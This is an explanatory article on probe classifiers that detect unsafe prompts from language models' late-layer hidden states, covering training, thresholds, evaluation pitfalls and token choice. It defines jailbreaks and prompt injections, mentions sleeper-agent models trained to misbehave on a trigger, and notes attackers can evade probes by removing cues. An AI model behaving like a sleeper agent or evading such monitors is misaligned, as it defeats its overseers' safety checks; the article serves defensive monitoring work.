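# Classifiers that detect unsafe inputs from the late-layer hidden states of language models

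## What is a hidden state, and why might it show that a prompt is unsafe?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting one small piece at a time. To do this, a model first converts the prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states, which differ consistently between kinds of prompts. Researchers and AI companies train small classifiers on hidden states to tell whether a prompt is malicious. Such a classifier uses these numbers rather than the text, so it can flag a prompt before the model starts its answer.

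### From prompt to prediction

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, each vector has 3,584 numbers. At this stage, the token "bank" has the same vector in a prompt about rivers as in a prompt about money.

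A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and mixes in material from them in proportion to the weights. This is how "bank" picks up the nearby word "river". The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. (Papers usually call it the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. That name also belongs to a kind of classifier, so "feed-forward" is the safer word for the part inside the model.)

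A token's hidden state at a given layer, also called an activation, is its vector after that layer. A 200-token prompt produces 5,600 hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B, one for each token at each layer.

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state of the final token, rescales it and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. The process then repeats with that token added to the text. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token of the prompt has a hidden state that can draw on the whole prompt. This is why most detectors use that token's hidden state.

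### The residual stream

A layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the attention output, and m(ℓ) is the output of the feed-forward part, which takes h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) as its input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the rule repeatedly to trace the hidden state back to the token's starting vector. The hidden state after layer 20 is that vector plus 20 attention outputs and 20 feed-forward outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

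The hidden states of neighbouring layers are therefore similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a layer adds a vector that is at right angles to the running sum and a tenth as long, the cosine similarity between the states before and after is 0.995. If the added vector is three tenths as long, the similarity is still 0.96. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making models run faster, reports that in OPT, a family of models from Meta, the additions were nearly at right angles to the running sum and much shorter than it, except in the first layer.

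A second reason for the high similarities is anisotropy, meaning that a transformer's hidden states point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated states look alike. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, gave this explanation for the similarities close to 1 that they found between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B. One remedy is to subtract the average vector at each layer before comparing. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) did that and still found neighbouring layers fairly similar, more so in larger models, so the resemblance is not just an artefact of the measure. It is also strong in the second half of the stack, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers, apart from the last few, change the running sum much less than earlier ones do.

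Two adjacent late layers therefore hold mostly the same information, but they are not interchangeable. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.995, the difference between them can matter, because a classifier can put nearly all its weight on the few directions that changed.

The update rule above is standard but no longer universal. In the DeepSeek-V4 models, each token has several parallel vectors instead of one (DeepSeek, 2026). Every layer takes a weighted mix of these vectors as its input and adds its output back to each of them in learned proportions. *GHC* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) points to other recent large models with similar designs. A detector for such a model has no single vector per token and layer to read, so its builder has to choose whether it reads one of the vectors, a mix, or all of them.

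### Probes and guard models

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the prompt. The training method is usually logistic regression, which also converts the score into a probability. A linear probe on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, compared with about seven billion in the model. Other probes are multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks with at least one hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries between safe and unsafe prompts.

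Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term "probe" in work on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Researchers then applied probes to language models, first to detect grammar and later to detect properties relevant to safety, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. By 2026, Google DeepMind was using probes in public versions of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

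The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A guard model has to process the whole text itself. Kramár and colleagues, who compared their probes with general language models prompted to do the same job, note that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. A probe avoids most of that cost because the main model already computes the hidden states to answer, and the only extra work is the probe's arithmetic.

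There is reason to think that hidden states contain information about whether a prompt is harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a model computes the first token of a refusal from the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. If it refuses one prompt and answers another, those hidden states must differ. This argument is weaker for the prompts that a detector most needs to catch, which are the harmful ones that the model answers despite its training. Their hidden states might still show that they are harmful, but experiments are needed to find out.

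### What counts as an unsafe input

The simplest unsafe prompt is a harmful request, such as a question about how to make counterfeit money. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The writer may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or encode the request. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to redirect the model. The attacker is whoever wrote the page or e-mail, and the user may be innocent.

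These categories overlap, and a detector learns whichever distinction its training labels mark. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) labelled each prompt only by whether the request inside it was harmful. They started with pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share almost all their words. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. For the jailbreak data, they put both requests inside the same wrapper, taken from 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings. For the injection data, they put both inside the same tool output, e-mail or web page.

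A probe that had only learned to recognise jailbreak templates would do no better than guessing on this data. A company might still want such a probe, because people with ordinary questions seldom ask the model to play a persona without rules. Some injections fall outside the scheme because their source is what makes them unsafe. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is a harmless request from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's web page. Results reported as "jailbreak detection" or "injection detection" may therefore measure different things in different papers.

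### Decodable and used

A probe can decode a property from hidden states if it predicts the property correctly on new examples. This accuracy does not show that the model uses the property, meaning that the model's output would change if the property were absent from the states. The probe and the model are separate systems, so later layers may not use the information that the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes this as one of the main limitations of probing.

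To test whether a model uses information in its hidden states, researchers change the hidden states and see whether the model behaves differently. Refusal is the best-known example in safety work. Barez and colleagues describe finding a refusal direction by averaging the hidden states of prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average for similar prompts that it answers. Adding this direction to the hidden states or removing it can strongly change how often a model refuses. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction in refusing, but not that the direction represents harmfulness, because a model can refuse harmless prompts or answer harmful ones.

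Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that much of what a truth probe relied on in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, had little effect on the model's answers. They told the model to answer factual questions falsely and used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at layer 20 of 42 into thousands of separate features. Then they ranked the features twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. About 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other,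 with shared features flipping 12% and probe-only features 8.5%.

Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that changed the model's count when swapped, although probes could recover little about the count from them. A probe's failure to recover information is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

A detector needs only the first claim. Barez and colleagues make this point with sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, and building it didn't require knowing how the model used the trigger. This was an easy case, though. The researchers who built the detector thought the hidden states of the two groups lay so far apart that many directions would have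 separated them.

Whether the model itself uses the information a probe reads still matters when attackers are expected. If a probe relies on a cue that the model ignores, an attacker can remove the cue to evade the probe, and the model will comply just as before. Decoding a label from hidden states also doesn't show what the probe has detected. It may be the harm in a request or, as *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues, the phrasing and vocabulary of the training examples.

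### How to measure a detector

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of unsafe prompts flagged, FP the number of safe prompts flagged and FN the number of unsafe prompts missed. All of these depend on the score threshold for flagging a prompt. AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

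A hypothetical detector is tested on 1,000 unsafe and 10,000 safe prompts. It gives high scores to 300 unsafe prompts and 10 safe ones, middling scores to 650 unsafe and 490 safe, and low scores to the rest. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.957. The table compares flagging only high scores with flagging both high and middling scores.

| Threshold | Unsafe flagged | Unsafe missed | Safe flagged | Safe passed | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
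|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 700 | 10 | 9,990 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.46 |
| Loose | 950 | 50 | 500 | 9,500 | 95% | 5% | 0.78 |

This detector misses 70% of unsafe prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though its AUROC is 0.957. Both can be true because AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A detector could catch nothing until its false positive rate reached 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

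Busy services have to work in that narrow range. Suppose a million prompts arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are unsafe. The loose threshold catches 950 and raises 49,950 false alarms. The strict one catches 300 and raises 999. The strict threshold now has the higher F1, 0.26 against 0.04, although only the mix of prompts has changed. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on a service where unsafe prompts are rare.

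Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC, which makes differences between good probes easier to see but still averages over all thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, and gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight. They worked on cybersecurity, where a request for help with an attack can look much like a request from someone defending a network.

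## How is such a classifier built and trained?

To build a probe, developers run each prompt in a labelled set through the language model once, then briefly train the probe on the resulting hidden states.

### Labelled prompts

The builder collects prompts labelled safe or unsafe and splits them into separate groups for training the probe, setting its threshold and testing it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set aside a fifth of these to choose the probe's settings. They used another 1,000 or 5,000 safe prompts to set the threshold and several thousand more prompts to test the probe. In their second round of experiments, they also kept near-duplicates in the same group, because a test prompt that rewords a training prompt makes a probe look better than it is.

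A few hundred examples can be enough to train a usable probe. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to tell whether the latest tool result an AI agent had received contained an injected instruction. With 256 training examples, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were absent from training. With the full training set, which for one model contained 25,271 examples, the best probe for each of eight models scored between 0.934 and 0.979. Those figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked each model's best layer by its score on the same test data.

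### From prompt to stored vector

Chat models take their input in a fixed format called a chat template. It surrounds the user's words with special tokens that mark who is speaking, often adds a system message, and ends with tokens that open the assistant's turn. The builder should use the same template when training the classifier as when running it, because the surrounding tokens affect the hidden states.

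The model then processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, without writing an answer. This pass computes the hidden states at every layer, so saving them from three layers takes no more computation than saving them from one. The builder keeps one token's hidden state at each chosen layer. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used the last token of the user's message, while Dong and colleagues used a token just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

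At this stage, it is easy to read the hidden state from the wrong position or the wrong layer. Software often processes prompts in batches and pads the short ones with filler tokens, so the last position in a row may hold filler instead of the end of the prompt. Layer numbering also varies. Fomin counts from 0, so "layer 31" is the last of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Other software numbers the starting vectors 0 and the last layer 32.

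At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes, so saving one vector from each of three layers for 100,000 prompts takes about 2.5 gigabytes. The builder can train many probes on the saved vectors without running the language model again.

### Standardisation

Some of the numbers in a hidden state vary far more than others. Standardisation puts them all on the same scale:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ

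Here hᵢ is the i-th number in the hidden state, μᵢ is its average over the training prompts, and sᵢ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies. After this step, every number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training set. This makes training steadier and the usual penalty on large weights more even, since a number that varies little would otherwise need a large weight to have much effect.

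The averages and standard deviations must come from the training prompts alone, because including test prompts would leak information about the test set into the classifier. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the data takes a turn as the test set. The usual precaution, described in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), is to refit the standardisation each time on the other four fifths.

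A linear probe doesn't need a separate standardisation step once it is deployed. Dividing each weight by sᵢ and adjusting the constant gives a probe that takes the raw hidden state and returns exactly the same score.

### The linear probe and the MLP as formulas

A linear probe turns the standardised vector z into a probability p that the prompt is unsafe:

p = σ(w·z + b)

The part in brackets is the weighted sum from the previous section, applied to z instead of h. Its constant b is called the bias. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5.

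A two-layer MLP adds an intermediate step:

u = ReLU(W₁z + b₁)

p = σ(w₂·u + b₂)

Each row of the matrix W₁ works like the weights of a linear probe, and b₁ holds one bias per row. ReLU replaces negative results with 0 and leaves the others unchanged, which gives the hidden units u. The output weights w₂ and bias b₂ then combine these units into one score. Without ReLU, the two steps would amount to a single weighted sum, and the MLP would be a linear probe with extra parameters. The network is called "two-layer" because it has two sets of weights, but it has only one hidden layer.

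MLP probes vary in size. Fomin used 512 hidden units. *SafeSwitch* (2025), a method that makes a model refuse when a probe detects danger, uses 64, after tests in which the number and size of the layers made little difference. A later section covers whether an MLP is better than a linear probe.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 6). Over the training prompts, the three averages are (1, 0, 4) and the standard deviations are (0.5, 1, 4). Standardising gives:

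z = ((2 − 1)/0.5, (−1 − 0)/1, (6 − 4)/4) = (2, −1, 0.5)

Given the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5), a linear probe with weights (0.5, −0.4, 1.2) and bias −0.8 computes a score of 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.2. The sigmoid function converts this score into a probability of 0.77 that the input is unsafe.

An MLP with two hidden units has two rows of weights. Say the first row is (1, −0.5, 1) with bias −1, and the second is (−1, 1, 2) with bias 0.5:

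unit 1: 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2

unit 2: −2 − 1 + 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, and ReLU turns it into 0

With output weights (1.2, −2) and bias −0.9, the score is 1.2 × 2 − 2 × 0 − 0.9 = 1.5, and the probability is σ(1.5) = 0.818. The second unit had no effect on this prompt because its output was 0, but it would lower the score on a prompt where its output is positive. The MLP can therefore apply different weights in different regions of the input space, which allows its decision boundary to curve.

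### Training with cross-entropy

Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one prompt is:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one, so one of the two terms is always zero. If the prompt in the example is unsafe, the loss is −log 0.818 = 0.20. If it is safe, the loss is −log 0.182 = 1.70, which is higher because the loss increases with the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label.

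The training program uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For an output weight, the slope is (p − y) times the hidden unit's value. If the example prompt is unsafe, p − y is −0.182. With a step size of 0.1, the first output weight rises from 1.2 to 1.236 and the output bias rises from −0.9 to −0.882. Those two changes alone raise the probability from 0.818 to 0.831. Training repeats this over many small batches of prompts. Dong and colleagues used batches of 64 and went through the training data five times.

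A probe can easily fit its training data too well. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 3,200 prompts perfectly, even a random one, because there are more weights than prompts. A perfect training score therefore means nothing, and builders add a penalty on large weights to discourage such fits. Shire and Kim minimised:

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses)

The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, is a penalty, and a smaller C gives it more influence. For every model, a C of 0.001 or 0.003 worked best in tests on the held-out fifth of their training prompts. This is much stronger regularisation than the default of 1 in their software. Fomin kept C at 1.

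### How many parameters a probe has

Parameters are the weights and biases adjusted during training. The table gives the classifiers' parameter counts for a language model whose hidden states each have 4,096 numbers. Joining the hidden states from three layers end to end, one of several methods covered later, gives an input of 12,288 numbers.

| Classifier | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
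| Linear, one layer | 4,096 + 1 | 4,097 |
| Linear, three joined layers | 12,288 + 1 | 12,289 |
| MLP with 1,024 hidden units, one layer | 4,096 × 1,024 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 1 | 4,196,353 |
| MLP with 1,024 hidden units, three joined layers | 12,288 × 1,024 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 1 | 12,584,961 |

Nearly all of an MLP's parameters are in W₁, which has one weight connecting each input number to each hidden unit. The largest classifier in the table has about a thousand times as many parameters as a linear probe on the same input, but it is still tiny compared with an eight-billion-parameter language model.

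### Setting the threshold

The classifier's probability depends on the share of unsafe prompts in its training data, so 0.5 is not always the right threshold for flagging a prompt. If half the training prompts were unsafe, a well-calibrated probability of 0.818 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 that a prompt is unsafe in a population that is also half unsafe. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.45%.

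A better method is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold to match. Shire and Kim used the lowest score that at most 1% of held-out safe prompts reached, which is roughly the tenth-highest score in a set of 1,000. This method needs only safe prompts, but they must resemble the service's real traffic.

Setting the threshold also requires many safe prompts, because a threshold based on ten prompts depends partly on chance. If the safe prompts are a random sample of the traffic, a threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores will have a true false positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With the fiftieth-highest of 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

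A classifier with a strict threshold can miss many harmful prompts. Shire and Kim trained linear probes on hidden states averaged over the prompt's tokens. On AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset from Nvidia, the probes had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.92, but at the 1% threshold they caught only 37% to 42% of the harmful prompts. Two of the same models did better on WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, with AUROCs of about 0.97 and recall of about 70%.

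The threshold is valid only for the exact version of the language model it was computed on. Shire and Kim replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version and kept the same probe and threshold. The false positive rate on AEGIS 2.0 rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006. The scores had shifted upwards together, which kept their ranking nearly the same but put more safe prompts above the threshold. Running the stored safe prompts through the new model and recomputing the threshold brought the false positive rate back to its target.

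### Scoring a new prompt

Once deployed, the program takes the hidden state from the same token and layer as in training, standardises it with the stored averages, applies the formula and compares the result with the threshold. This classifies the input before the model starts to answer.

*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live service, includes a small example of the whole procedure. The developers split 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They installed the probe about halfway up the model's 12 layers and set the threshold at 0.5. A friendly remark about a recipe scored 0.025, and GPT-2 continued generating. An insult scored 0.991, and the software stopped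 the model after one token. The example shows how the procedure works more than how accurate such probes are, since insults are much easier to detect than disguised harmful requests.

### The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface*

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained MLP probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful content in three public datasets. They reported these results:

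| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The probes' only input is the final layer's hidden state at the last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Khatri and colleagues mention no chat template, standardisation or choice of threshold. Their network has two outputs, one for safe and one for harmful, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. This is equivalent to applying a sigmoid to the difference between the outputs, and picking the more likely label is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

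The classifier's design comes from *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), in which Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues also trained an MLP on final-layer hidden states as a guardrail. It has six layers of weights, which take the input from 4,096 numbers to 2,048, 2,048, 512, 512, 64 and finally 2.

Khatri and colleagues give the size as 12.6 million parameters, but these layers total 13.93 million, with 8,390,656 in the first, 4,196,352 in the second and 1,344,706 in the other four combined. The first two come to 12.59 million, so the published figure may cover only those, or the experiments may have used slightly different sizes. By coincidence, those two layers have 12,582,912 weights, exactly as many as W₁ in an MLP with 1,024 hidden units on three joined layers, so the figure of 12.6 million is not evidence that the probes read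 three layers.

#### Why WildJailbreak gave 99%

The 99% score is for classifying direct requests, not for detecting jailbreaks. WildJailbreak has about 161,000 jailbreak-style prompts and 100,100 direct requests, and Khatri and colleagues used only direct requests. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, GPT-4 wrote all the direct requests, half of them harmful and half benign. The benign ones share keywords with harmful requests or touch on sensitive topics. One example is a question about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi.

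Each prompt's label was therefore set before GPT-4 wrote it, so nobody had to judge borderline cases. In one published example of a harmful prompt, the user asks the model to diagnose their symptoms and say whether they have a psychotic disorder. People might disagree about whether that prompt is harmful, but the probe only has to predict which kind of prompt GPT-4 was asked to write. Khatri and colleagues then split the prompts at random into training and test sets, so GPT-4 wrote the prompts in both. Any consistent difference in how GPT-4 phrases harmful and benign requests would help the probe on both sets.

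Fomin's results suggest how much a classifier's score can rise when its training and test prompts come from the same datasets. A linear probe on the final layer of the chat version of the same model had an AUROC of 0.997 on new prompts from datasets it had trained on, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Khatri and colleagues did not test on datasets left out of training.

The labels in the other two datasets are messier. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge each question and answer together, and a pair counts as safe if the answer defuses a harmful question. The same question appears with several answers, so a probe given only the question must give the same score to pairs with different labels. Khatri and colleagues say their probes classify prompts but do not state whether the input included the answers. The crowdworkers agreed on the safety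 label 82% of the time. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 71% on a test set with the same mix.

*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, whose prompts come from real conversations and from sets written to provoke models. At least three annotators labelled each item, judging the whole dialogue where there was a reply, and the majority verdict became the prompt's label. Agreement was about 74%, which shows that many cases are hard to call, but this is not a strict ceiling on F1 because a majority vote is more reliable than one annotator. Shire and Kim's linear probes also did worse on AEGIS 2.0 than on WildGuardMix, which suggests that the data is a source of difficulty.

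#### The comparison with guard models

Khatri and colleagues compared their probes with guard models, using F1 scores for the guards from earlier papers. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe scored 83.5%, higher than WildGuard (81.9%) and Llama Guard 3 (77.3%). On BeaverTails, it scored 82.7%, higher than Llama Guard 2 (71.8%) but lower than WildGuard (84.4%) and the best guard, BeaverDam (89.9%).

The probe had an advantage on AEGIS 2.0 because it was trained on other examples from that dataset, while the guards it was compared with were not. Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard on AEGIS 2.0, which would have made a fairer comparison, but it was not included. BeaverDam, which was trained on BeaverTails, scored seven points higher than the probe.

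The abstract describes the probes as competitive with guard models more than 1,000 times larger. A guard with seven billion parameters is about 556 times the size of a 12.6-million-parameter probe, or about 500 times the size implied by the probe's layers. Only GPT-4, at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, is more than 1,000 times larger. The probes are still much smaller than the guards, and they ran in under a millisecond.

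Khatri and colleagues also conclude that safety information in the hidden states is "organized in linearly separable form". Their experiment cannot support this, because a six-layer MLP like theirs can separate groups that are not linearly separable. Training a linear probe of 4,097 parameters on the same stored vectors would have tested the claim.

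## Why read the last token, and what does it miss?

Most detectors read the last token because its hidden state is the only one that can contain information from the whole prompt. But that state is a single vector, and signs of an unsafe request can be weak there even when they are strong at earlier tokens.

### Causal attention

Causal attention lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the question "How do I kill a frozen process?", the hidden state at "kill" would be the same if the next words were "my neighbour". The hidden state at the question mark can reflect the whole question, including the harmless object, "a frozen process".

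In the first layer, the last token mixes in the starting vectors of earlier tokens. In the second layer, it mixes in those tokens' states after the first layer, which already contain information from the tokens before them. By the late layers, information from a word near the start of the prompt may have reached the last token both directly and through many tokens in between.

The last token's hidden state may not keep everything in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 200-token prompt produces 819,200 numbers at each layer, and the last token holds only 4,096 of them. Attention weights also add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest. With equal weights, a 10-token request inside a 1,000-token prompt would get 1% of the total. Trained models spread their weights very unevenly, but they learn to do so by predicting text, not summarising prompts. The last token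 doesn't need to hold everything the model will use in its reply, because each new token can attend to the whole prompt again.

### The last token against an average

The simplest alternative to reading the last token is to average the hidden states of all the tokens, but this dilutes signs of harm that appear in only a few of them. If 10 tokens out of 200 carry such a sign and the others carry none, the sign is a twentieth as strong in the average.

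Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, report a very large advantage for the last token over averaging across tokens. They trained probes on 1,000 descriptions of explicit images and 1,000 sentences about pleasant scenes at home. One test set, SneakyPrompt, has prompts that replace sensitive words with innocent-looking ones to get past the filters of image generators. Averaging was 33.2% accurate on this set, about 60 points below the last token.

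Liu and colleagues attribute the averaging probe's 33% to dilution, but dilution should push a probe towards guessing, and 33% is worse than guessing. Their other results imply that 40% to 50% of the prompts in this test set were unsafe. If the mix was the same in this comparison, the averaging probe flagged a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones. It had probably learned some feature of the training sentences that predicted the wrong label on new data. This is one result on one dataset, for an unnamed model.

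*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) made the same comparison with a detector that looks up the most similar stored examples. In tests on two models that accept images as well as text, the last token had the higher F1 in three of four settings.

| Model and input | Last token: safe flagged | Last token: unsafe missed | Last token: F1 | Average: safe flagged | Average: unsafe missed | Average: F1 |
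|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 6.0% | 23.2% | 0.850 | 85.7% | 12.3% | 0.719 |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.5% | 34.3% | 0.792 | 83.0% | 13.6% | 0.717 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0% | 29.3% | 0.829 | 1.7% | 24.2% | 0.857 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 10.7% | 0% | 0.963 | 40.0% | 0% | 0.875 |

Averaging did worse on text than its F1 scores suggest. The text test set had 913 unsafe and 600 safe prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.753, higher than averaging achieved with either model. But F1 depends on the threshold, so we can't tell from it whether averaging ranked the prompts badly or only raised all their scores.

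Averaging does much better on AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on nine datasets with malicious prompts, leaving each one out of training in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over all tokens gave a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the last token. The figures were 0.95 and 0.94 on Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.91 and 0.92 on Gemma-4-12B. The two kinds of probe were also fitted in different ways, so these small gaps are weak evidence that either choice of tokens is better. Shire and Kim's probes also ranked prompts well using averaged states. The last token is a sensible default, but the 60-point gap is not typical.

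### Learned weights

A probe can also learn how much weight to give each position. Wu and Wei compared learned weights with the last token alone and with a plain average, using the last 64 positions at one layer in each of three Qwen2.5 models. The task was to tell whether short factual statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", were true.

The last token was best on all three models with 100 labelled examples, but learned weights were best with 10,000. The table gives the differences in AUROC.

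| Model size | Last token's lead over learned weights, 100 labels | Labels at which learned weights took the lead | Learned weights' lead over last token, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.028 | 3,162 | 0.046 |
| 7 billion | 0.057 | 1,000 | 0.040 |
| 32 billion | 0.065 | 316 | 0.025 |

A likely reason is that the last token's hidden state already summarizes the input, while a probe with learned weights must be trained on examples to determine which positions matter. The advantage of learned weights may also shrink with a lot of data. On the largest of the three models, it was only 0.008 with a million labels.

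Wu and Wei found a similar crossover with a bigger probe that scores every token using all layers. The last-token probe was ahead by 0.28 with 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model. The bigger probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. The two probes differ in which layers they read as well as which tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of token position.

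These results may not carry over to detecting unsafe inputs, because judging truth is a different task from judging harm. The statements are also single sentences, so 64 positions probably cover all of the text, whereas a harmful request can appear hundreds of tokens before the end of a jailbreak.

### Which token is last?

"Last token" can mean several things, because a chat template adds tokens after the user's words. Fomin lists five in Llama-3.1's template: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. Fomin's "last user token" is the end-of-turn marker, which is part of the template but comes directly after the user's last word. The blank line is the last template token, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. Wu and Wei read the corresponding newline in Qwen's template.

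All five tokens can attend to the whole prompt, but which one a probe reads can matter a great deal. Fomin trained linear probes on layer 31, the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their accuracy on some of the datasets, each of which was held out of training when used for testing.

| Left-out dataset | Unsafe content | End-of-turn marker | Last template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail | Injections in e-mails | 71.4% | 29.1% |
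| InjecAgent | Injections in tool results | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| BIPIA | Injections in e-mails, code and tables | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 65.0% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| All 17 datasets, weighted by size | | 81.8% | 78.9% |

The end-of-turn marker has the better overall average only because of LLMail, which supplies nearly 10,000 of the 105,000 prompts. Without LLMail, the last template token would lead 84.1% to 82.9%. It also did better on 11 of the 17 datasets.

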